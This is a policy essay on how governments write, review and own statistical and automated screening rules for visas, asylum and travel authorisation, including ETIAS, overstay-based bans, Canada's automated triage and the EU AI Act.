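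Both rulings interpret an older directive, and it is uncertain how far they apply to the common EU list. The preamble to the 2026 amendment says that national judges should mainly examine the applicant's own situation and should refer doubts about an EU-level designation to the Court of Justice. A common list would mean little if judges in each country could set aside different parts of it, but a referral takes time, and an applicant at the border may have only 12 weeks. Peers argues that using the preamble to limit national review would breach the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. His argument is persuasive, because the Court relied on that right in *Alace*.

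### Overstay rates and student visas

The United States has used country statistics to restrict entry itself. President Trump's proclamation of 4 June 2025 barred or limited entry for nationals of 19 countries, and for many of them it cited the share of visitors or students who had overstayed. For Chad, it cited a visitor overstay rate of 49.54% from a report on fiscal year 2023, which had ended 20 months earlier.

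The proclamation set no percentage at which a country joins or leaves the list, so a fall in overstaying does not entitle a country to removal. It ordered officials to report within 90 days, and every 180 days after that, on whether each restriction should continue. The EU's travel authorisation system also has a six-month review. Fixed reviews require someone to look at the list, whereas the EU's asylum exception relies on an authority to notice a change, and the UK's nationality list lasts until officials replace it. In December 2025 a second proclamation added many countries and eased the restrictions on one, Turkmenistan.

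A coup can have opposite effects under the European and American rules. It strengthens asylum claims, so the recognition rate tends to rise and the EU's rule eventually stops applying. It also gives visitors to the United States a reason not to go home, which can raise the overstay rate and strengthen the case for barring others from their country.

Australian officials can quickly tighten student visa requirements without waiting for yearly data. The system assigns each country and education provider an evidence level based on its past visa records, and the two levels together determine how much proof of funds and English ability an applicant must provide upfront. In January 2026, outside the regular update, the government reportedly moved India, Nepal, Bangladesh and Bhutan to the highest level because of "emerging integrity issues". Such a change can stop a new fraud early, but genuine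 students must immediately meet the stricter requirements, and the stated reason includes no figures they could dispute.

### Why small groups give unstable rates

A country with few travellers or asylum seekers can cross a threshold by chance. If 10 of 50 travellers overstay, the rate is 20%, but an official using that rate to predict how the next group will behave has to allow for chance. The usual 95% confidence interval, a range of underlying rates reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 11% to 33%. If 100 of 500 travellers overstay, the rate is still 20%, but the interval is about 17% to 24%. Both intervals are too narrow if families overstay together.

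Suppose 20 small countries each send 50 travellers a year, and the true risk of overstaying is 15% for all of them. In a typical year, about four of the countries would have an overstay rate of 20% or more by chance. If a government restricted those four, most of their rates would probably fall the next year. The government might credit the restriction, although nothing about the travellers had changed.

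The EU's asylum list contains many groups smaller than this. Eurostat's *Countries of citizenship with an asylum recognition rate for international protection* (2026) has 118 entries. Of these, 23 are based on fewer than 30 decisions and are flagged "low reliability". Another 18 had no decisions, so they have no rate that could be below 20%, but Eurostat lists them anyway. Dominica had fewer than 30 decisions, so its rate of 17.6% must be three grants out of 17. One more grant would have raised the rate to 23.5% and taken the country off the list. If a quarter of all such claims deserved protection, three or fewer grants in 17 decisions would still occur by chance about a third of the time.

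In groups of this size, late corrections to the data can affect a country's rate as much as chance can. The Commission told governments that Eurostat will not republish the list when states revise their data, and that national authorities must check the live database. An authority that relies on the published list could therefore fast-track people whose country's corrected rate is above 20%.

Combining three years of decisions would make the rate for small countries more stable but slower to reflect a coup. Exempting nationalities with fewer than 30 decisions from the rule would be simpler. Authorities would lose little, because even 23 such countries together account for fewer than 700 decisions a year, compared with more than 800,000 across the EU.

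## Rules written for anticipated scenarios

Some officials write scenario-driven rules, which they adopt for a situation they expect or imagine, before anyone has observed a pattern in data. Recognition rates and overstay rates describe what people have already done, so they are little help in planning for a crisis that hasn't happened yet.

Suppose British officials read reports that the army in Nadia's country may seize power. They could wait until visitors from there start to claim asylum and then write a profile of the claimants, which would be a rule based on an observed pattern, like the profile about forged bank statements. They could start examining every first-time traveller from the country now, which would be a scenario-driven rule. Or they could write a profile now and switch it on only if the army acts, which would be a contingency plan.

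A plan places no burden on travellers while it is inactive. The EU adopted one such plan, the Temporary Protection Directive, in 2001, after the wars in the former Yugoslavia. It allows member states to protect large numbers of displaced people without first examining each asylum claim. EU governments first activated it on 4 March 2022, eight days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, to protect people fleeing the war. The directive concerns protection rather than screening, but it shows that governments can put a prepared rule into effect within days of an event.

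### The case for acting early

A crisis can change the risk in a group of applicants within days, and the argument for scenario-driven rules starts from this fact. However, the change may not be the one officials fear, since a war can also close airports and visa centres.

Records of asylum claims and overstays lag by months, which is a good reason to write a rule early. The lag is a weaker reason to apply the rule early, because officials can activate a prepared plan when they see earlier signals, such as claims in neighbouring countries.

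Supporters of these rules must also assume that officials can work out in advance whom to check. Officials know which country worries them, but before an event there are no offenders to describe, so they can't know whether age, occupation or route will matter. Rules written for anticipated scenarios therefore tend to cover whole nationalities, or large parts of them.

Finally, the early checks have to prevent more harm than they cause. Suppose a country sends 100,000 travellers a year, and officials fear a plot that would put 50 dangerous people among them. If a rule flagged 20,000 young men, including 40 of the 50, one in every 500 people flagged would be dangerous. If officials think there is only a 10% chance that the plot exists, the expected number falls to four, or one in 5,000. A government might accept flagging that many people to stop a bombing, but it is hard to justify doing so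 to prevent overstaying.

Even a rule that passes this calculation is hard to prove wrong. After a year without an attack, supporters can say the rule deterred one and critics can say there was never a plot. Officials could learn more by examining the flagged files. If they found no false identities or hidden contacts in 2,000 of them, the plot would look less likely, though a careful plotter might leave no trace.

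Nothing prompts officials to remove the rule, either. When a profile is based on forged documents, screeners eventually stop finding forgeries, and a competent reviewer will notice. But when an anticipated scenario doesn't occur, no event leads anyone to review the rule. An official who deletes it also risks blame if the crisis comes a month later, and gets no credit if it never comes.

### How well forecasts have done

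Better forecasts would strengthen the case for acting early, but forecasters have done worst with sudden shocks. In February 2015, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees forecast 300,000 asylum applications for the year. It raised the figure to 450,000 in May, and in August the government predicted that 800,000 people would come. The government later put the number who arrived that year at about 890,000, nearly three times the February forecast.

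The size of the error depends on whether one counts arrivals or formal applications. The May forecast missed roughly half the people who arrived in Germany in 2015. But the authorities couldn't register people as fast as they arrived, so Germany received only 476,649 formal applications that year, and the forecast was 6% below that number. A department that judged its forecasters by registered applications would have thought they did well.

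Forecasts can fall short even after a crisis has begun. Soon after the invasion of Ukraine, the UN refugee agency planned for up to four million refugees over the following months. More than four million had left within five weeks of the invasion.

In 2022, Carammia, Iacus and Wilkin published a forecasting system built in response to the unexpected rise in asylum applications in 2015–16. It combines official statistics with data on events and internet searches, and models the flow from each country of origin to each EU country separately. Because it refits the models on a moving window of recent data, it can adapt as the causes of migration change. It forecasts asylum applications up to four weeks ahead, which is useful for finding beds and interpreters but too short to justify a rule that will stay in force for six months.

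Average error figures can also make a forecasting system look more reliable in a crisis than it is. If a model is off by 5% in 59 months out of 60 and misses 90% of the claims in the month after a coup, its average error is about 6.4%, even though it failed in the one month for which a scenario-driven rule would have been written. Anyone using forecasts to support such a rule should ask for the errors in past crises separately.

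### How the EU will write its travel risk indicators

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will test these ideas on a large scale. Travellers from visa-exempt countries such as the United States, Canada and the UK will have to apply online before visiting 30 European countries. According to slides published by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO (2025), the system will process about 95% of applications within minutes. If the software finds a match, staff will examine the application, which may take up to 30 days in exceptional cases.

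The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) created ETIAS to look for security, illegal immigration and high epidemic risks. Its Article 33, *The ETIAS screening rules*, describes an algorithm that compares each application with specific risk indicators. The European Commission must first define the risks, using six kinds of evidence:

- statistics from the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new border register, on groups with abnormal rates of overstaying or refusal at the border;
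- ETIAS's own statistics on groups with abnormal rates of refused authorisations;
- correlations between answers on the application form and later overstaying or refusal at the border;
- member states' evidence about security threats;
- member states' evidence about abnormal overstaying or refusals of entry in their own territory;
- reports of epidemics from member states, the EU's disease-control agency and the World Health Organization.

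Most of these types of evidence require something to have happened already. For overstaying, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Decision of 23.11.2021* (2021), which sets out the evidence in more detail, requires a state to show an abnormal rate and number of overstayers in a specific group compared with other groups. The group must also have a known size and composition. A state that only expects a coup to lead to overstaying does not have these figures.

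For security threats, the decision lets states rely more on anticipated scenarios. A state must describe the frequency, trends and effects of past incidents. If it can't, it may send a justification instead, but it must still list known facts and evidence. Intelligence about a planned attack would probably be enough, but a general worry about an unstable country should not be.

A broad definition of security could let officials write rules for more scenarios. *Europe's uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes a challenge to Belgium's law implementing ETIAS. The challenge is now before the EU Court of Justice. Belgium counts threats to public order, internal security or a single member state's international relations as security risks. Officials can imagine many more threats to international relations than threats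 of terrorism.

After defining the types of risk, the Commission specifies the actual risks in a further legal act. Article 33 requires a review of these risks at least every six months, and a new act where necessary. States must also review their own analyses every six months, or sooner if new information requires a change, and are reminded in advance. The two reviews can happen at different times, so if the list of risks is reviewed on 30 June and a state sends its new analysis on 1 July, the list could be based on the January analysis until the end of December.

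The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, found a bigger weakness in the draft of the Commission's act, which required officials to remove risks that were no longer valid but gave them no rules for deciding which those were (EDPS, 2021). The regulator suggested comparing the number of people flagged with the number finally refused, and checking for discrimination. It also questioned a clause that allowed an overstay rate below the threshold to count as a heightened risk.

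The EU is adding similar rules to its system for short-stay visas. EDPS's *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Decision on specifying the risks* (2022) found that the draft for that system was missing the same rules. The draft also let officials depart from the normal way of assessing statistics if a particular risk required it, provided they explained why. This flexibility might help after a sudden change, but it would also let officials accept weaker evidence for a scenario they already believed in.

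Next, the ETIAS Central Unit, which is part of the EU border agency Frontex, turns the risks into indicators. An indicator can combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education, and type of job. It must be targeted and proportionate, and it can't consist only of age or sex. It also can't use information that reveals race, religion, political opinion or several other protected characteristics, though nationality isn't one of them.

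The Central Unit assesses indicators before and after using them, and may revise or delete them. It must consult the ETIAS Screening Board first, but only has to take the board's opinion into account. Statewatch's *‘Travel intelligence’* describes the board as made up of representatives of Frontex, the EU police agency Europol and every national ETIAS unit. The board meets twice a year, but the Commission's draft asked it to give its opinion on new or revised risks "without delay", so consulting it need not hold up an urgent change.

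A second body, the Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, advises the first. Frontex's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board* lists five members: Frontex's fundamental rights officer and representatives of Frontex's consultative forum, the EDPS, the European Data Protection Board and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA). They carry out regular appraisals and make non-binding recommendations.

The board's advice conflicts with a simple reading of Article 33, which lists nationality and city of residence as permitted fields. Statewatch reports that the board's guidance note on discrimination gives both as examples of prohibited indicators, since they can stand in for race or ethnic origin. The note uses the example of Detroit, where about 80% of residents are African American. One way to reconcile the note with Article 33 is to allow the fields in general but forbid any indicator in which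 they act as a substitute for race. The Central Unit would have to test each indicator for this, but it would have no cases to test when an indicator is written for an imagined threat.

### Starting without a record

ETIAS had still not started in late 2026. The EU originally planned to launch it in 2021, and after several delays settled on the last quarter of 2026. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported that the EU dropped that target in August. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told governments before their October summit that the system would start in 2027, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju*. There is no official date, but Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* cites a Polish newspaper report that Warsaw expects a launch between April and June 2027.

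Until ETIAS starts, two of the six kinds of evidence don't exist. Nobody has applied yet, so there are no refusal rates and no application answers for analysts to compare with later overstaying.

The border register has limited data. УНІАН's *ЄС досі не визначився з датою запуску системи платного в'їзду ETIAS* (2026) reports that the register began in stages on 12 October 2025 and became fully operational on 10 April 2026. During the summer, states could suspend fingerprinting at the busiest crossings to shorten queues. If ETIAS opened on 1 April 2027, the register would have just under one year of records from full operation, collected while border staff were still learning to use it.

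The register also lacks several details that indicators can use. It holds passport details, facial images, fingerprints and entry and exit records, according to Gulf News' *ETIAS pushed back again, Europe gives no new launch date*. Passports give age, sex and nationality, but not education or occupation. Since Article 33 forbids indicators based only on age or sex, an early indicator drawn from the register would almost have to use nationality. This could push ETIAS towards the broad nationality rules that critics of scenario-driven rules object to.

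Reliable links between answers on the ETIAS form and overstaying are unlikely before 2028. Applications will be voluntary for at least the first six months, and the people who apply early may differ from those who wait. If ETIAS launches on 1 April 2027, the voluntary period would last until about 1 October. Someone who travelled that day could stay for 90 days, so could not overstay until the end of December. For some time after the voluntary period, travellers making their first trip since it ended could still enter without an authorisation.

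The Central Unit could begin with very few indicators and rely on checks against police and border databases while it collects evidence. It could also test the first indicators by recording which applications they would have flagged, without acting on the matches. Analysts could then compare the matches with later overstays. Waiting a few months to act would be hard to defend for a credible threat of attack, but is acceptable for most migration risks.

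Little is publicly known about the indicators the unit has prepared. Frontex's public register has an entry titled *Specific risk indicators of the ETIAS Central Unit*, but the entry does not describe them. The Guidance Board was already working on the screening rules in 2023, according to eucrim's *First Report of ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board Available*. FRA's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets* reports that in June 2025 the board discussed the method behind the rules and the criteria for assessing indicators before use. FRA reports that the board was again discussing how to evaluate the rules before and after use in April 2026, when the official launch was at most eight months away.

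Once ETIAS is running, its own refusals will count as evidence for new indicators, which could create the same feedback loop as in the Dutch visa system. An indicator written for an imagined threat could then gain statistical support even if the threat never appears.

### What the EU Court said about criteria fixed in advance

The EU Court of Justice has ruled on a similar kind of screening. EU law requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to national police units, which check the data against databases and "pre-determined criteria" for terrorism and serious crime. On 21 June 2022, in case C-817/19, the Court upheld the law but interpreted it narrowly.

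The Court held that "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, "without human intervention or review". Such a system could make it impossible to find out why the software had flagged a passenger, so the passenger might be unable to challenge the result in court. The ruling doesn't clearly prevent analysts from using a program to find patterns, if people then decide which criteria to adopt and the program can't alter them. Statewatch summarises the ruling more broadly, as a ban on using AI to identify risk criteria.

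A model that retrained itself overnight after a coup would fail this test, but one like Canada's, whose rules change only when the department changes them, would avoid that particular objection.

The criteria must also be targeted, proportionate and specific, and the authorities must review them regularly. The Court said the criteria should take account of circumstances that point away from guilt as well as towards it. Neutral wording isn't enough if a criterion puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The judges had reason to worry about mistakes, because human reviewers rejected at least five of every six automated matches in 2018 and 2019.

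Criteria can be fixed before screening begins without being written for events that have not happened. The Court wanted criteria aimed at people whom the authorities could reasonably suspect of involvement in terrorism or serious crime. A rule that flags everyone of one nationality because their country's government might fall would be hard to justify under that standard.

The judgment interprets the law on passenger data, so it doesn't bind ETIAS directly. But its reasoning about a fair chance to challenge a decision rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also applies to ETIAS. Article 33 makes the Central Unit responsible for revising indicators and requires it to consult the Screening Board. Software that rewrote the indicators by itself would bypass both the unit and the board.

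Applicants may still find it hard to contest a bad rule. Riehle (2025), in *Protecting Applicants' Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch*, describes a Guidance Board note that calls for clear reasons, access to files and transparency when a refusal relies on algorithmic profiling. However, Völkerrechtsblog's *The processing of health related data* points out that the right to see and correct personal data concerns the national unit's decision on the application, not the screening rules behind it. A traveller could therefore win an appeal while the indicator continued to flag similar applicants.

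### A test for scenario-driven rules

Before a scenario-driven rule takes effect, a government should be able to write down what will trigger it, how much evidence will keep it in force, when it will expire, and who is responsible for it.

Article 33 doesn't require a trigger, but a rule should have one, and it should be an event that outsiders can recognise. "Growing instability" is too vague, because officials can always find some. "The army removes the elected government" is clear enough, and makes the rule a contingency plan that affects nobody until that happens. Officials should apply a rule before the event only if they have specific evidence of a threat too serious to wait, such as intelligence about an attack.

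Officials should set the evidence threshold before they see the results, so that they can't adjust it to keep the rule. Suppose 1% of visitors from Nadia's country normally claim asylum within 60 days of arriving, and officials predict that a coup will raise the rate to 6%. They could agree to keep the rule only if at least five of the first 150 visitors after the coup claim asylum within 60 days. The chance of reaching five is about 95% if the prediction is right and under 2% if the rate is still 1%.

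Extra checks may stop the people who would have claimed asylum, so officials could exempt a random group of applicants who match the rule and count asylum claims among those who receive visas. For a security threat, they could instead count what the checks uncover, such as false identities.

With an expiry date, a rule written for a scenario that never happens ends unless someone makes a case for keeping it. ETIAS has six-month reviews, but neither Article 33 nor the 2021 decision provides for an indicator or a risk to lapse if officials miss a review.

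The treaty under which eight central and eastern European countries joined the EU in 2004 offers a precedent. Existing members feared a rush of workers, so the treaty let them restrict access to their labour markets before anyone knew how many would come. They could do so freely for two years, for another three if they notified the Commission, and for a final two if their labour market faced a serious disturbance or the threat of one. That seven-year limit is far too long for a screening rule, but requiring more justification at each renewal would work equally well over periods of 90 days.

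The rule's owner needs the power to switch the rule off and a duty to report what it has found. For an ETIAS indicator, a state reports the threat, the Commission specifies the risk and the Central Unit writes the indicator, so all three share responsibility. The Central Unit is the natural owner because it can delete the indicator, but it will usually depend on the reporting state to tell it when a security threat has passed.

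## Who may change a rule and who answers for it

As with an ETIAS indicator, several bodies may share responsibility for keeping a screening model accurate. The work consists of seven tasks:

1. noticing that a country has changed, from data or from the news;
2. interpreting the change with knowledge of the country;
3. proposing an update to the rule or model;
4. approving the update;
5. checking that it is lawful;
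6. auditing the rule later to see whether it works;
7. correcting past decisions that a wrong rule affected.

### When one person does everything, or nobody does

Noticing a change and interpreting it usually take different knowledge. Suppose an analyst in London sees that the profile of Nadia's hospital has stopped turning up forged bank statements. She can't tell from the figures whether the forger has gone or has just got better. A colleague in the country may have heard about an arrest, but may not know that it affects a profile in London. Unless it is someone's job to connect the two facts, the profile stays in force.

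A profile needs approval from someone other than the officer who proposed it, because that officer already believes the evidence for it. Audits are also weaker when an organization reviews its own work. Before IRCC launched its visitor visa model, Canada's National Research Council reviewed the method and called it excellent. Nalbandian objects that, because the Council is a federal body, the government was in effect assessing itself. The Council's opinion is worth more than IRCC's own because the Council hadn't built the model, but a reviewer outside government would have had less reason to be lenient.

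Giving every task to a different person would be a mistake, because each extra signature delays an urgent change. The person who notices a problem can sensibly propose the fix, but no one should both propose and approve a change, or both own a rule and audit it.

Correcting past decisions is the task most likely to have nobody assigned to it. Suppose reviewers find in September that the hospital profile has been wrong since March, and delete it. This helps later applicants immediately, but not the 60 people the profile matched in those six months, who waited longer and may have been refused because of it. They don't know they matched it, so they can't complain. The department can find them only if it recorded which rule matched each application. Someone must then reread the refusals, in which officers will have given reasons other than the profile.

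### Canada's decision-maker of record

A Director General, a senior manager at IRCC, formally approved the officer-written rules for automatically approving visitor visa eligibility before they went into the system. According to Nalbandian, that official then became the decision-maker of record for every eligibility approval the system issues, so that a human would be responsible for each one.

Nalbandian objects that the Director General never sees the files, and she finds it unclear why someone so far from the cases should be accountable for how the system sorts them. She also found no public explanation of what part, if any, the Director General plays when an applicant challenges a decision.

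Distance from the files matters less than she suggests for keeping rules up to date, because the Director General can change a rule and a junior officer close to the files cannot. The arrangement has a different weakness, which is that the system only approves eligibility, and hardly anyone contests an approval. Applicants with a grievance are mostly in Tiers 2 and 3, where an officer decides. The Director General therefore answers for the decisions people are least likely to challenge, and no named official answers to an applicant for putting her in a slower tier.

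A second official has wider duties under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which covers most federal departments. The April 2023 text gives these duties to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, unless the department's head names someone else. That person must:

- monitor the system's outcomes on a schedule;
- validate that its data are relevant, accurate and up to date;
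- consult the department's lawyers from the concept stage;
- publish an algorithmic impact assessment before launch, and update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes.

The impact assessment is a questionnaire that places a system on one of four levels, from little or no impact (I) to very high impact (IV). IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a member of Parliament, lists seven assessments, including the one for visitor visa triage, all at Level II. At that level, the department must normally consult at least one qualified expert before launch and publish the review or a summary of it. The expert may work for another government institution. A Level II system needs no special approval to operate, while a Level III system needs approval from the head of the department and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

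According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department that significantly modifies a running system must check it against the directive again and complete a new impact assessment. The department may also have to update its legal advice and privacy assessment.

These duties work well when the software changes but poorly when conditions abroad change. A coup alters neither the functionality nor the scope of a visa model, so it doesn't trigger a reassessment. The official could still discover that the model is outdated through scheduled monitoring or the duty to keep data up to date, but the directive sets no interval for the monitoring and doesn't define "up-to-date". Peer review takes place before launch, and a new crisis abroad doesn't require another review.

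Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada told Parliament that neither the department nor any employee had been found in breach of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and that it had received a perfect score for compliance in a government-wide management review. A department with an outdated model can still comply, because compliance mostly means following a process. Before the government amended the directive in June 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had proposed that the assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how the system is fair and effective, and send it to the Secretariat before launch. That approval would make it harder to deny responsibility later, but it wouldn't cover changes in a country after launch.

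After the invasion of Ukraine, Canada's immigration department (IRCC) opened a separate emergency programme in March 2022 instead of relying on its visitor visa model. It later automated part of the programme using rules written by officers. Unlike the visitor visa tool, these rules could give some applicants final approval without an officer. The department published its impact assessment on 11 January 2023, almost ten months after the programme opened. If it followed the directive, the automation started no earlier than that date.

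### American rule reviews after the 2025 cuts

The United States has used a different check, in which offices outside the border agency review its rules. US Customs and Border Protection screens travellers with the Automated Targeting System, which compares their details with watchlists and with patterns that officials consider suspicious. The patterns draw on officers' experience, trends, past cases and raw intelligence, according to the *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) from the Department of Homeland Security, the agency's parent. Travellers don't receive a score. If a traveller matches a rule, an officer checks that the person is still of official interest. Users can also define their own rules for local operations, which makes it harder to keep track of all the rules.

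The system's data are updated more often than its rules have to be. DHS's 2012 *Privacy Impact Assessment* explains that corrections in the source databases reach the system in or near real time and that supervisors recheck each user's access twice a year, but neither safeguard shows whether a pattern still predicts anything.

DHS has said that its Privacy Office, its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties and its lawyers regularly review the traveller rules to check that they don't burden legitimate travellers unnecessarily. This separates the legal check from the people who write the rules. The privacy review has a firm basis, since DHS told Congress in a 2016 report that three statutes give its Chief Privacy Officer authority to review data-mining programmes. But that authority doesn't oblige the officer to examine each rule by a certain date.

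The checks had gaps long before 2025. In 2011 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that DHS agencies' policies did not sufficiently require them to evaluate whether data-mining systems were effective. A civil rights review cannot fill that gap, because a rule can be lawful in form and still catch nobody. Congress also wants a yearly report on data mining, but DHS did not submit the one for 2020 on schedule. The next report, dated August 2022, covered both 2020 and 2021, and the privacy group EPIC suspects that DHS released it only because EPIC had asked for it.

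In March 2025 DHS dismissed large numbers of staff at its civil rights office and two ombudsman's offices. It said the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement with "bureaucratic hurdles", according to Roll Call's *Spending bill would solidify Trump cuts in DHS oversight* (2026). The article also describes a compromise bill from January 2026 that proposed cutting the civil rights office's funding by 77%, from $43 million to $10 million.

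The best-documented loss is the detention ombudsman's office, which inspected detention centres and had little to do with targeting rules. NPR's *DHS blames funding lapse for shutdown of internal detention oversight* (2026) reports that the office had over 100 staff at the start of 2025 and five a year later, and closed in spring 2026. The civil rights office does have a role in the rule reviews, but the evidence about its remaining capacity concerns complaints. A former employee stated in a court filing that it can no longer carry out "meaningful investigations", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Admin Shutters DHS Watchdog Amid Rampant and Growing Detainee Abuse*. It is unclear whether the rule reviews have continued. If they have, the civil rights office, one of the three reviewers, has far fewer people to read the rules.

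The department's complaint about delay has some merit when an office must clear a new rule before officers can use it. It has much less merit as an objection to reviews of rules already in use, because those rules stay in effect during the review.

### A risk tool that stopped recommending release

Officials can also change a screening tool when nobody has measured a change in risk. Since 2013 the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, has used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whom to detain while their deportation cases proceed. It rates a person's danger to the public and risk of absconding. It originally recommended detention or release, and officers could override the recommendation.

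In 2018 Reuters reported that ICE had removed the "release" recommendation from its risk assessment tool in 2017 to match President Trump's enforcement policy. The tool could still rate someone as low-risk but could no longer recommend release.

Between 2013 and June 2017, ICE released about 47% of the people it had rated low-risk in the New York area, according to figures from a lawsuit by the New York Civil Liberties Union. From then until September 2019, it released about 3%. Both figures cover only people rated low-risk, so it is hard to attribute the fall to a more dangerous group of detainees. The software change may not explain all of the fall, because officers were also working under new instructions at the time. In March 2020, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the practice in New York.

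In 2015 the department's inspector general found the original tool ineffective in determining whom to release. That was a reason to test and repair it, but ICE kept the ratings and removed one of its possible answers.

An elected government may decide, within the law, to accept less risk than its predecessor did. It should record that decision as a change of policy, and a politician should answer for it. Analysts should answer for changes based on new evidence. After a coup abroad, for example, a minister may want stricter checks before there are any data. If officials record those checks as an updated risk estimate, a later reviewer will look for evidence that never existed and won't know whose decision to question.

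### What the EU's AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility between a provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and a deployer, which uses it. An immigration department that builds its own model is both. The Act classifies some migration systems as high-risk, including those that assess the risk posed by people who intend to enter the EU and those that help officials examine visa or asylum applications.

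Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also keep collecting data on how it performs in use. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, which is short for a screening model because a visitor can overstay more than six months after being screened.

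A deployer with reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and tell the provider and the supervising authority. These duties could apply when a model wrongly singles out a nationality after a coup, because that could endanger fundamental rights, but probably not when a model misses a rise in overstaying.

A "substantial modification" is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its purpose. The modified system needs a new compliance assessment, and a deployer who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties. A provider that wants to retrain a model quickly after a crisis should therefore describe such retraining in the original assessment. As with Canada's directive, the crisis itself is not a modification, so the provider has to detect it through monitoring.

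None of these duties applies to migration systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments adopted that June moved the date to 2 December 2027, as Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) attributes the delay largely to unfinished technical standards, including those on human oversight. Under the 2024 text, systems that public authorities already use when the duties begin have until August 2030 to comply.

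The 2024 text of the EU's AI Act gives AI components of the EU's large migration databases, including ETIAS, until 31 December 2030 to comply if they enter service before 2 August 2027. The amendments appear to have left that date unchanged. ETIAS may fall outside the Act altogether, because the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. An indicator that officials draft by hand from border statistics could therefore not count as AI under the Act, even though it affects a traveller in the same way as a learned rule would.

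### Whether people notice a faulty model

These duties help only if the people who watch a model notice when it goes wrong, and most experiments suggest they often don't. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre recruited 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system designed to be fair, and others used a generic one that discriminated. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice.

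An experiment with American hospital clinicians is closer to the case of a faulty country rule, because the model was wrong about a recognisable group. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

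Some of the clinicians also saw images highlighting what the model had relied on, which could have exposed the bias. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, slightly less than without the images, but chance could explain the difference. This suggests that officers may not catch a bad rule even if the software shows them why it flagged someone.

Training may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. Half received sound advice from a chatbot and scored 84.9% on average. The other half, whose advice contained deliberate errors in some cases, averaged 73.3%. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few doctors, but its direction matches the larger study.

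Officials may trust software no more than they trust colleagues. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. This is only mildly reassuring, because an officer who defers to any confident adviser will also defer to an outdated model.

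The best evidence for human oversight comes from a real workplace. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made the screening tool show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though they hadn't been told about the fault and some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

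The difference is probably due to what people knew. The hotline staff had spoken to the callers and could look up family records, so they had information that didn't come from the score. A visa officer who has just read about a coup has such information about the country, but not about the applicant, whose form looks the same as it did last week. Visa officers also rarely find out whether they were right, and in the UK they have only minutes for a non-complex case. The experiments therefore probably overstate how well such an officer would do, though nobody has run one with visa staff after conditions in a country changed.

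### Why an override doesn't repair a rule

Even the hotline staff could protect only one family at a time, because overriding a faulty tool doesn't fix it. Overrides lead to a repair only if someone collects them and looks for a pattern, which no single officer can see.

Suppose the profile of Nadia's hospital now covers staff at several hospitals and matches 120 applications a month, shared among 40 officers, or three each. Forged statements used to turn up in 8% of them, and the rate has fallen to 1%. At the old rate, an officer would have found no forgeries in 78% of months, so she can't conclude from finding none now that the rate has fallen. The department should expect about ten forgeries a month at the old rate. Finding only one or two would be strong evidence of a change, because at the old rate it would find two or fewer less than once in 300 months.

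The department can do this calculation only if the software records which rule matched each application and what the officer found. When a rule is too strict, the error may not show up as an override. If the UK tool wrongly marks a case as complex, an executive officer reads the file and grants the visa, and nobody would record that as a disagreement with the tool. To find these errors, as with Canada's Tier 2, a reviewer has to check how often officers approve applicants the tool sent for closer scrutiny.

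Officers may overreact to a coup, so their collected overrides can also mislead. Before changing the rule, its owner should have someone who knows the country read a sample of the files, and should later check what happened to the people who received visas. The owner needs a set date for that review and the power to act on it, or the records will go unread.

### One coup, three systems

Suppose the army seizes power in Nadia's country a year after ETIAS comes into full use, and today's rules still apply. Citizens of her country need a visa for the UK and Canada but not for short visits to the EU, so all three systems screen them.

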